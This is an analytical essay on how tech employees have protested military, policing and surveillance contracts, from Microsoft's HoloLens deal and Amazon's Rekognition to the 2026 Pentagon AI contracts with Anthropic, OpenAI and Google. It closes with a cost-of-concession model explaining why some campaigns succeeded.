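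An open letter followed in February 2019, days before Microsoft launched the second version of HoloLens. Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) reprinted the letter and reported that more than 50 employees backed it. Within days more than 250 did, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’* (2019). The employees asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons, and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. Their case centered on the contract's stated aim of "increased lethality." They argued that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had never developed a weapon.

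Eric Abbruzzese, an analyst at ABI Research, disputed that description in the E-Commerce Times article *Microsoft Defends Jumping in AR Bed With Military*. He said nothing about the planned use was inherently "weaponized", although the Army could take it in that direction. The signers had a stronger complaint about consent. Engineers had built HoloLens believing it would help architects, surgeons and piano students, and the Army contract changed the purpose of work they had already finished.

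Nadella rejected the demand within three days. The programme grew into an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). But soldiers complained that the headsets caused headaches, eye strain and nausea, and in a 2022 test they hit fewer targets with them than with their existing equipment, according to Nieberg's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* (2026). In February 2025, Microsoft asked the Army to transfer the contract to Anduril, and the Army agreed that April, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The Army then gave up on the HoloLens-based design. It had spent about $1.8 billion, and nearly 10,000 headsets were going into storage, according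 to Nieberg.

Microsoft left the project six years after the signers asked it to, for unrelated reasons. None of the official reviews attributes the programme's failure to staff opposition. The Army kept looking for a combat headset, and has since given Anduril a $159 million contract and a start-up called Rivet a $195 million contract to develop prototypes of a successor.

### Amazon's face recognition: refusal, then a moratorium

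In June 2018, 500 Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos about Rekognition, the company's software that compares a photograph of a face with a database of faces and lists likely matches. They feared that police would use it against immigrants and Black protesters. They also wanted Amazon to stop hosting Palantir, which supplied software to ICE. Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, told a staff meeting that November that the company believed strongly in Rekognition's value to its customers, including the police. He said Amazon would cut off customers who broke its terms or violated people's constitutional rights. Bezos had already told a conference that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

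By June 2020, the decision looked different. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had found that Amazon's software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women about 31% of the time and made no errors with lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed both tests, partly because the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended to police. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition, and other cities had followed. Within weeks of George Floyd's murder, selling surveillance tools to police became an embarrassment.

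By then, Amazon also had little to lose by giving way. One sheriff's office in Oregon, the best-known police customer, paid only a few dollars a month for the service. IBM had just abandoned the business, so Amazon would not be alone, and Microsoft announced a similar restriction the day after Amazon did. Amazon said in a short statement that a one-year pause might give Congress time to pass rules, and did not mention employees.

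Amazon's managers had known for two years that some of their engineers objected, and had not acted. The protests and IBM's exit explain the timing much better than the engineers' objections do.

Congress passed no law within the year, and Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. The moratorium was always narrower than the employees' demand. It covers police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, but Rekognition's other functions remain on sale, and organisations that search for missing or trafficked people could keep using face matching. In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to find weapons, nudity and other items in images. Amazon said this did not breach the moratorium. Police forces could also still buy face recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI, so Amazon's withdrawal affected their choice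 of supplier more than their access to the technology.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. That October, more than 90 employees at Google and more than 300 at Amazon backed an open letter asking both companies to withdraw and to cut all ties with the Israeli military. The employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Some of them joined outside activists in a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid, which continued for years with petitions, street protests and a few public resignations.

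Google said Nimbus was for ordinary government ministries such as finance, health and education, and was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". In April 2024, Time published details of a draft contract under which Google would advise Israel's Ministry of Defence on its use of the cloud. Days later, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and, according to Platformer's *How the tech industry soured on employee activism*, fired 50 people in connection with the protests.

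Withdrawing from Nimbus would have been harder than letting Maven expire. Israeli officials said in 2021 that the terms prevented Google and Amazon from shutting off services or denying them to particular government bodies. In October 2025, The Guardian and its Israeli-Palestinian partners reported that the companies could not restrict Israel's use of the products even if it broke their standard terms of service. If so, they had given up the power that Microsoft used against the Israeli unit a month earlier. Conceding to employees would have meant breaking a contract with a government, as well as losing the revenue. Employees had their best chance to stop Nimbus before the companies signed, but hardly any employees knew about it then.

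### The 2024 letter at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had a particular reason to object to military customers. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise that its technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes. Google later integrated the laboratory more closely with the rest of the company and sold its models through Google Cloud, whose customers include armed forces.

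In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter that cited the reports on Israel. They wrote that they were not concerned with the politics of any particular conflict. They asked management to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using DeepMind's technology, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent such use in future. Time revealed the letter in August and reported that the signers felt they had received no meaningful response. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had told a staff meeting that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Google said it was complying with its AI Principles.

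About 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the letter, roughly the same share as had signed the Maven letter at Google, and many of them had the scarce skills that are supposed to give employees leverage. They still got less than the Maven signers. Their letter stayed private for three months, few signers publicly threatened to leave, and no contract was about to expire. Google gave up its pledge on weapons nine months after the letter, and in 2026 it agreed to a new deal with the Pentagon.

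### Should staff opinion decide?

Microsoft made the fullest case for refusing. Nadella told CNN that the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Brad Smith, the company's president, had set out the reasoning four months earlier in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). The US military answers to the president, Congress and the courts, and laws have long governed dangerous weapons. If a few hundred engineers, who don't answer to voters, could deny the Army a tool, they would have a power over defence policy that nobody had given them. Colleagues with opposite politics could then claim the same power, and might refuse to supply the health service or tax office of a later government they disliked.

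In a PCMag report carried by MacSurfer, one of the employees behind the HoloLens letter replied that the demand had "nothing to do with supporting the military or not". The employee objected to making tools that harm people. Microsoft's argument also has a gap, because electing a government does not oblige any particular company to sell to it, and a government that one supplier turns down can go to another. The argument would be strongest for a company with no competitors, but every company in these contracts had some. Elections also do little for people who cannot vote in them, such as migrant children at the US border or Palestinians in Gaza.

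Smith also argued that Microsoft could do more good as a supplier than as a critic, telling Versano and Heath (2018) that it would be more persuasive if it stayed engaged. He noted that the company had sued the federal government several times over surveillance and immigration. GitHub's employees answered that their company had stayed engaged for two years while immigration policy grew harsher.

Whether a supplier can influence how a customer uses its products depends largely on the contract. Microsoft's terms let it disable services for the Israeli unit in 2025, but Google and Amazon apparently have no such right under the Nimbus contract. A company that claims to have this influence should therefore be able to name the uses it forbids and explain how it would detect them. Microsoft did neither in its replies on ICE and HoloLens in 2018 and 2019.

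Managers were right that their staff disagreed with one another. Microsoft employs many military veterans, and a Google engineer told ITPro for *Big tech's internal uprising* that most colleagues were "somewhat pragmatic" and thought the company did more good than harm. Smith offered anyone at Microsoft who objected to a project help moving to another. Letting people transfer respects the consciences of both sides, and it is probably the best answer for someone assigned to a weapons project. But it leaves the contract in place, and it does not help engineers who never learn how their code will be used, which was the HoloLens signers' complaint.

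Critics could most easily point to the small number of signers. About one Microsoft employee in 500 supported the HoloLens letter, and The Register (2019) noted that a British petition called "Justice for cats" had attracted 806 names. Even In These Times, which sympathises with the protesters, calls them a small fraction of the workforce. A petition shows only the views of those who sign it, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to sign. But the employees who stay silent have not endorsed the contract either. Some may agree with the letter but fear for their jobs, and a company that wanted to know could run an anonymous survey.

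Nadella said the decision was "not about 50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people". By that reasoning, a larger petition would have made no difference, because he was rejecting the idea that employees should have a vote.

On that point the companies have the better argument. Employees are not a representative public, and a majority of them could be wrong about a war or indifferent to people abroad. But most of these campaigns asked for more than a veto over one contract. The HoloLens signers wanted an outside board, the Microsoft employees who wrote about ICE wanted a human rights policy, and the DeepMind signers wanted a body to police military use. The case for those demands is that employees may know what a product can do before legislators or journalists have heard of it, which holds even if staff opinion is unrepresentative. A company could also meet them while leaving the final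 decision with its executives. Salesforce went some way towards this with its ethics office. Microsoft already had an internal AI ethics committee, AETHER, but the HoloLens signers complained that they could not see how it worked and that it had failed to stop the Army contract.

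## The Pentagon contracts of 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In 2018, Microsoft argued that a company should not withhold technology from an elected government. In 2026, the Pentagon put a similar principle into its contracts. On 9 January, its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed in 2025 to build AI prototypes for the armed forces. The Pentagon now wanted their models on its classified networks too.

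Anthropic refused the term, while OpenAI and Google accepted it. Staff at both companies objected, so the three cases allow an unusually direct comparison, although the companies did not decide independently. By the time Google signed in April, its managers had seen how the government punished Anthropic and how the public treated OpenAI.

### Anthropic refuses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for these customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control.

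In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can lawfully buy people's data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore allows what most people would probably call mass surveillance.

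Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

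Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

Anthropic's leaders made this decision. In the court's account of the negotiations, Amodei and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, exchange arguments and draft clauses by email, and staff pressure plays no part. Amodei may well have expected to lose researchers if he gave way, but staff did not have to campaign to make him refuse. The case matters for staff dissent mainly because it showed every other AI company the harm that refusing the Pentagon could do them.

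### The supply chain risk designation

The Pentagon usually worries about supply chains because a foreign power might tamper with equipment before the military buys it. One of the laws it used against Anthropic, known as section 3252, defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." or otherwise subvert a national security system. The secretary can exclude a supplier that poses this risk from contracts for such systems. Hegseth had announced that contractors must also stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but the law gives the secretary no power to require that.

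Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic's executives had grown more hostile in the press, and complained that one of them had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic replied that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut its evidence. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and told him "we are very close here".

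Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

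Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the Pentagon. This designation rests on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but it trains the new versions that the Pentagon will need. The judges also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not to punish its opinions.

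Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her opinion, the law was meant for saboteurs, not suppliers that openly enforce limits on their products. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

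On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

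The financial damage is uncertain. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had started using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in April. Managers at other companies could not have counted on such an exception in February, when they had only the president's order to go on.

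### Support from rival companies' staff

Some of Anthropic's most visible support came from employees of its competitors. In late February, Google and OpenAI staff published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. They asked their leaders to jointly refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The number of signers grew from about 200 to nearly 900 within days, most of them at Google.

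The letter was meant to get the main suppliers to refuse together, so that the Pentagon couldn't replace one that refused with a competitor. It failed almost immediately, because OpenAI announced a deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. xAI also accepted the Pentagon's term, so the military would still have had a supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The employees signed in a personal capacity and argued that Anthropic's concerns about the technology were legitimate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they filed the brief in the Washington case on 13 March and again on 22 April. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations also submitted briefs on Anthropic's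 side, so it is impossible to tell how much the employees' brief influenced either ruling.

The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered its withdrawal from Project Maven, and Google employees' signatures on the brief added to their concern that the company might back out again. A customer's doubts could in principle help a staff campaign by delaying a deal, but they also give management a reason to show that staff no longer decide which deals go ahead.

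### OpenAI's deal and the backlash

Before the deadline, OpenAI had said it shared Anthropic's limits. Hours after Trump's order, it announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces the company's three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract let the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes".

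OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements would protect the red lines. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, so OpenAI could operate its own filters and check how the military was using the models. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* said the company was "confident" that nobody could use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance under the deal. It also said the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

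Critics focused on the wording of OpenAI's contract. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the ban on directing autonomous weapons applied only where law or policy required human control, and the Pentagon writes much of that policy itself. OpenAI replied, as quoted by the blogger drew337494 in *Perfectly Transparent*, that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. This reply does not address surveillance that was already lawful.

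Several employees criticised the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think the deal had been worth it. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment, argued that the contract's safeguards did little to limit its permission for all lawful use. On 7 March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned. She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. She objected partly to the speed of the decision, and spoke respectfully of Altman and her colleagues.

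By then, OpenAI had already changed the contract. On Monday 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, Altman said the company was adding to it. He conceded that OpenAI had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Notebookcheck's *OpenAI adds new guardrails to Pentagon deal after US surveillance backlash* reported that the new language prohibits domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. They would need a separate agreement to do so, which means OpenAI could later lift this restriction. None of the reported changes tightened the limit on weapons.

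### Staff or customers?

Kalinowski's resignation cannot have caused the amendment, because she left five days after Altman announced it. But about 100 OpenAI employees had already signed the joint letter, and Altman evidently thought he had to explain himself to staff, since his announcement on X was a repost of a message he had written for them.

Customers reacted just as fast and in much greater numbers. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day that Saturday. People called for a boycott, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. OpenAI had seldom faced a consumer revolt, and it was losing users to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon.

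Customers were probably the main reason OpenAI acted quickly, but staff and outside lawyers seem to have had more influence on what it changed. The clause about bought data addresses a specific gap in surveillance law, and people deleting an app are unlikely to have demanded it. This is a judgement based on the timing and content of the changes, since OpenAI has not explained who persuaded it. Nolan lists the employee dissent, the boycotts and the resignation together and attributes Altman's apology to the breadth of the backlash.

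The Pentagon also had to agree to the changes. It had just expelled the supplier whose model it was using in classified work and needed a replacement, so it had reason to accept wording that left the main permission in place. This was a partial change by the standards used for the earlier campaigns, because OpenAI kept the contract its critics had wanted it to refuse, but with a stronger limit on surveillance.

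### Google drops its pledge

Google had removed obstacles to a deal like this one over the previous year. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague announced that the company had revised its AI Principles to remove the 2018 limits on weapons and surveillance. Google would instead judge whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with democratic governments so that their values would prevail in AI development. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, thought this was plainly false (*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). Turner also saw a practical problem with the new test, because Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of a classified military use that nobody tells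 it about.

Turner based his campaign on another promise, which was still in force. In 2018, DeepMind as an organisation, and Hassabis and Dean personally, had signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google could rewrite its principles at any time, but it could not withdraw a pledge that its executives had made personally.

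### Turner's campaign

In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people, and Turner's first aim was to stop Google selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic the following month, he shifted to trying to prevent a military deal. He doubted petitions or even 100 resignations would sway Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean, who helped lead the company's Gemini models, would be far harder to replace, and Turner hoped Dean would threaten to leave.

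Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. By his count, more than 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division signed, most of them within a day or two. The New York Times reported on the petition at the time. Turner later regretted asking only for limits that would protect Americans from surveillance, because he had narrowed his demand before negotiations began.

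He then wrote a 25-page proposal, partly because he expected Pichai to answer any threat with vague assurances. It contained contract language that restricted autonomous targeting and the profiling of people without specific suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defence. It also proposed a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google's cloud division. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but all AI staff would learn that they had done so from a yearly report. Lawyers specialising in military and surveillance law advised on the draft.

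Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the proposal. In April, Turner sent it directly to Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues discussed it with Turner, but the senior staff never answered him. Throughout this period, managers assured him that Google would not sign an all-lawful-use deal.

Turner is the only source for the lunch, the managers' assurances and the fate of the proposal. He has a stake in how people judge the campaign, though he records his own mistakes and Dean's public support for Anthropic. His claim that Dean could have stopped the deal is much weaker. Because the contract contains no binding limits, Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave. But Dean might have made the threat without success, or Pichai might have feared the government more than losing his chief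 scientist.

### The April letter and the signed deal

In late April, as word spread that Google was close to signing, employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse classified AI work. Nearly 600 people had signed when the news leaked, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total later reached about 1,000. Within days, The Information reported that Google had signed the deal. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. through a group chat, because Google had not announced it to staff.

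The researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal or the letter, and suspected that management hoped people had "moved on" after the anger at OpenAI. This lack of awareness made the organisers' work much harder. OpenAI had announced its deal at a very conspicuous moment and set off a public argument. Google signed two months later, when "any lawful purpose" had become an ordinary contract term for AI use and no sudden consumer revolt reinforced the staff's objections.

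Management responded briefly, in a memo telling staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. It discussed responsible AI and military partnerships but did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Fear of those risks was reasonable after the Anthropic designation, but it explains Google's decision to sign better than it explains why Google got weaker limits than OpenAI had.

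Some internal checks still worked. Google had stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract after an ethics review. As with Dragonfly, reviewers with a formal role could block a particular project. But those reviewers have few individual projects to examine when a contract gives general permission for lawful use.

### The terms compared

The table compares the terms Anthropic defended, the terms OpenAI published and amended, and the terms reporters and lawyers have described in Google's contract.

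| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security uses, with two bans | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Ban | Ban on domestic surveillance, including with bought data | "Should not" happen, but no binding duty |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban only where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight, but no binding duty |
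| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | Separate agreement needed for the NSA | No limit reported |
| Safety filters | Risk scoring that Anthropic cannot see and that blocks nothing | OpenAI runs and updates its own | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| Means of checking or stopping a use | Contract only, with no view of the military's prompts | Filters and OpenAI staff, according to the company | No veto |

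Anthropic had the strictest bans but no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI emphasized this, arguing that its own filters offered better protection than the usage policies other laboratories mainly relied on. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that leaked in March. The disagreement is about what a filter can do when the contract permits the use it detects. If surveillance is lawful and the contract allows all lawful purposes, OpenAI might see it happening and have no right to stop it. The amendment strengthened OpenAI's position on surveillance by adding a ban for the filters to enforce, but its position on weapons still depends largely on government policy.

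Google's terms look weakest on both counts. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Nolan that Google had not obtained even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have, and that the company would have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with lawful use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

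That evidence is incomplete, as Bullock also cautioned, because OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract, and other clauses could undermine the ones it chose to show. In September 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the military had sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline an instruction. The phrase appeared in a contract document that the Pentagon released in a lawsuit, and a separate record showed that OpenAI agreed to that version on 6 February.

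OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Pentagon has since said that no current contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. Employees deciding whether to protest have to rely on much the same mix of company statements and leaks.

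### Resignations at Google

Turner left on 9 June without another job. The only other person he then knew to have quit over the deal was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said management had lost its "moral compass". Others may have left quietly, but two known resignations after a letter with about 1,000 signatures would not have given Google much reason to fear more.

Dean left in August. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but no public evidence links it to the Pentagon deal. Even if the deal was the reason, Dean left more than three months after Google signed, so his departure could have put pressure on the negotiations only if he told Pichai before the signing that he might go.

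Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. She began to question the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday.

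In a farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected their technology to do more good than harm. Turner said he would probably have stayed at Google a few more months without the deal, so binding limits on surveillance and weapons might have delayed his departure. Those limits would probably not have satisfied Liguori, who had come to oppose the race to build general-purpose AI itself. Some of the colleagues who stayed have turned to campaigning for union recognition.

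## Why some campaigns succeeded: comparing the costs to the company

In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract after nearly 5,000 employees objected. In 2026, it signed a far more permissive one over the objections of about 1,000. Both times, managers had to weigh the harm the protest might do to the company against what it would lose by giving way. By 2026, the protest was likely to do less harm than in 2018, and the company had more to lose by giving way.

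### Luders on disruption and concession

Joseph Luders, of Yeshiva University, developed this comparison in a study of the American civil rights movement. Many earlier researchers had looked for the causes of success in the movements themselves, such as whether they used violence, and their findings often conflicted. In *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, Luders (2010) instead asked why the people who receive a demand give in.

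He answers that they compare two losses. The cost of disruption is whatever the movement's actions cost the target, and it measures the movement's leverage. The cost of concession is the "actual or anticipated losses resulting from acceding to movement demands". A segregated shop facing a boycott, for example, might lose Black customers by refusing the demands and white customers by conceding. The target therefore also weighs how other people are likely to react, which *Local Struggles* (Luders, 2010) traces through a series of towns. The same tactic can also hurt one target much more than another.

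Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that Luders predicts:

| | Low cost of concession | High cost of concession |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of disruption** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds firm |
| **High cost of disruption** | Accommodator: gives way | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Google was an accommodator when it dissolved its AI ethics council in 2019, and Microsoft was a resister in the dispute over the Army's HoloLens headsets. OpenAI behaved more like a vacillator in March 2026, when it kept its Pentagon contract but added limits on surveillance.

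Disruption may work especially well against companies because a few senior managers make the decisions, so protesters have fewer ordinary ways to influence a company than a government (King, 2011).

The main objection to Luders is that people also act on conviction. Turner and De Fazio tested his theory on Northern Ireland in 1968, where William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced both civil rights marches and threats from loyalist supporters. The theory implies that Craig should have vacillated, but he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post, and went on opposing the movement for years.

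Conviction may matter at AI companies too. Anthropic kept its two bans even though the Pentagon had threatened to punish it. Fear of losing researchers may have contributed, but the decision is hard to explain by costs alone.

### The comparison as an inequality

For a staff campaign against a customer, Luders's comparison can take the form of an inequality. The company gives way when

**Q × R + S > V + F + G**

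The left side is the cost of disruption. Q is the number of employees managers expect to leave if the decision stands, R is the cost of each departure, and S is the cost of delay and bad publicity. The right side is the cost of concession. V is the value of the contract, F is the future business the company would lose, and G is any penalty the customer would impose.

This formula simplifies Luders's argument, which doesn't contain one. Q is an expectation, so a petition affects it only if managers take the signatures as a sign that people will leave. V can be tiny while the right side is large. GitHub, for example, kept a licence with the immigration agency ICE that earned it very little, probably because of the precedent that cancelling it would set, which works much like F.

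The theory becomes circular if a company's refusal counts as evidence that concession would have been costly, because no outcome could then prove the theory wrong. Luders tried to avoid this by using internal documents, interviews and newspaper reports to find out what targets thought at the time. Leaked emails provide similar evidence for Project Maven, but there is hardly any for the other campaigns.

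### Google in 2018 and 2026

The table below gives values for the terms in the inequality for Google's two Pentagon decisions. Dollar amounts other than R and S are profits, assumed to be 20% of revenue.

| Term | 2018 | 2026 | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, cost of one departure | $1 million | $1 million | Assumed |
| S, delay and publicity | $50 million | $50 million | Assumed |
| V, the contract | $3 million | $40 million | Revenue of $15 million and $200 million sourced, margin assumed |
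| F, later business | $150 million | $150 million | Forecast of $250 million a year sourced for 2018, three years of it assumed; 2026 assumed equal |
| G, penalties | $0 | $100 million to $1 billion | No penalty reported in 2018; 2026 assumed from Anthropic's estimate of its own losses |
| **Q at which the answer flips** | **103** | **240 to 1,140** | Calculated |

The 2018 figures for V and F come from sales emails that The Intercept published. The 2026 deal amended Google's existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. The table assumes that Google would have lost the whole contract by refusing, which is plausible because the Pentagon had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. The estimate for G is based on Anthropic's statement to a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions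 of dollars in contracts. The table uses a range of $500 million to $5 billion in revenue for that loss and assumes that Google would have lost the same amount.

On these figures, about a dozen resignations could not have changed Google's decision in 2018, because they would have brought the cost of disruption to $62 million, against $153 million for conceding. But managers had to guess how many more people would quit. Disruption would have matched the cost of conceding at 103 departures, about 2% of the people who had signed the letter, and a manager could easily have believed that many would leave.

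By the same reasoning, Google in 2026 would have had to expect 24% of the 1,000 signers to leave, even with the smallest penalty. With the largest, it would have had to expect more departures than there were signers. The letter had not yet reached 1,000 signers when Google decided. The Next Web counted just over 580 the day before the company confirmed the deal.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If each departure cost $5 million, the 2018 threshold would fall to 21 and the 2026 range to between 48 and 228. If Maven had been a one-off project, as managers told staff, F would be zero and bad publicity alone would have justified dropping it. The $250 million forecast may also have described the whole programme's budget instead of Google's share. The comparison between the years is more reliable than the individual numbers, because R and S are the same in both columns.

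S was probably lower for Google in 2026 than the table assumes, because the bad publicity over OpenAI's deal had largely passed by the time Google signed. A lower S would raise the threshold further.

### Signers as a share of staff

The Maven signers made up about 6% of Google's roughly 80,000 employees. Google now has about 180,000 employees, according to the blog of MindStudio, a software vendor, which is a weak source for headcount. If that figure is right, the 1,000 signers of 2026 were about 0.6% of staff, about a tenth of the Maven share.

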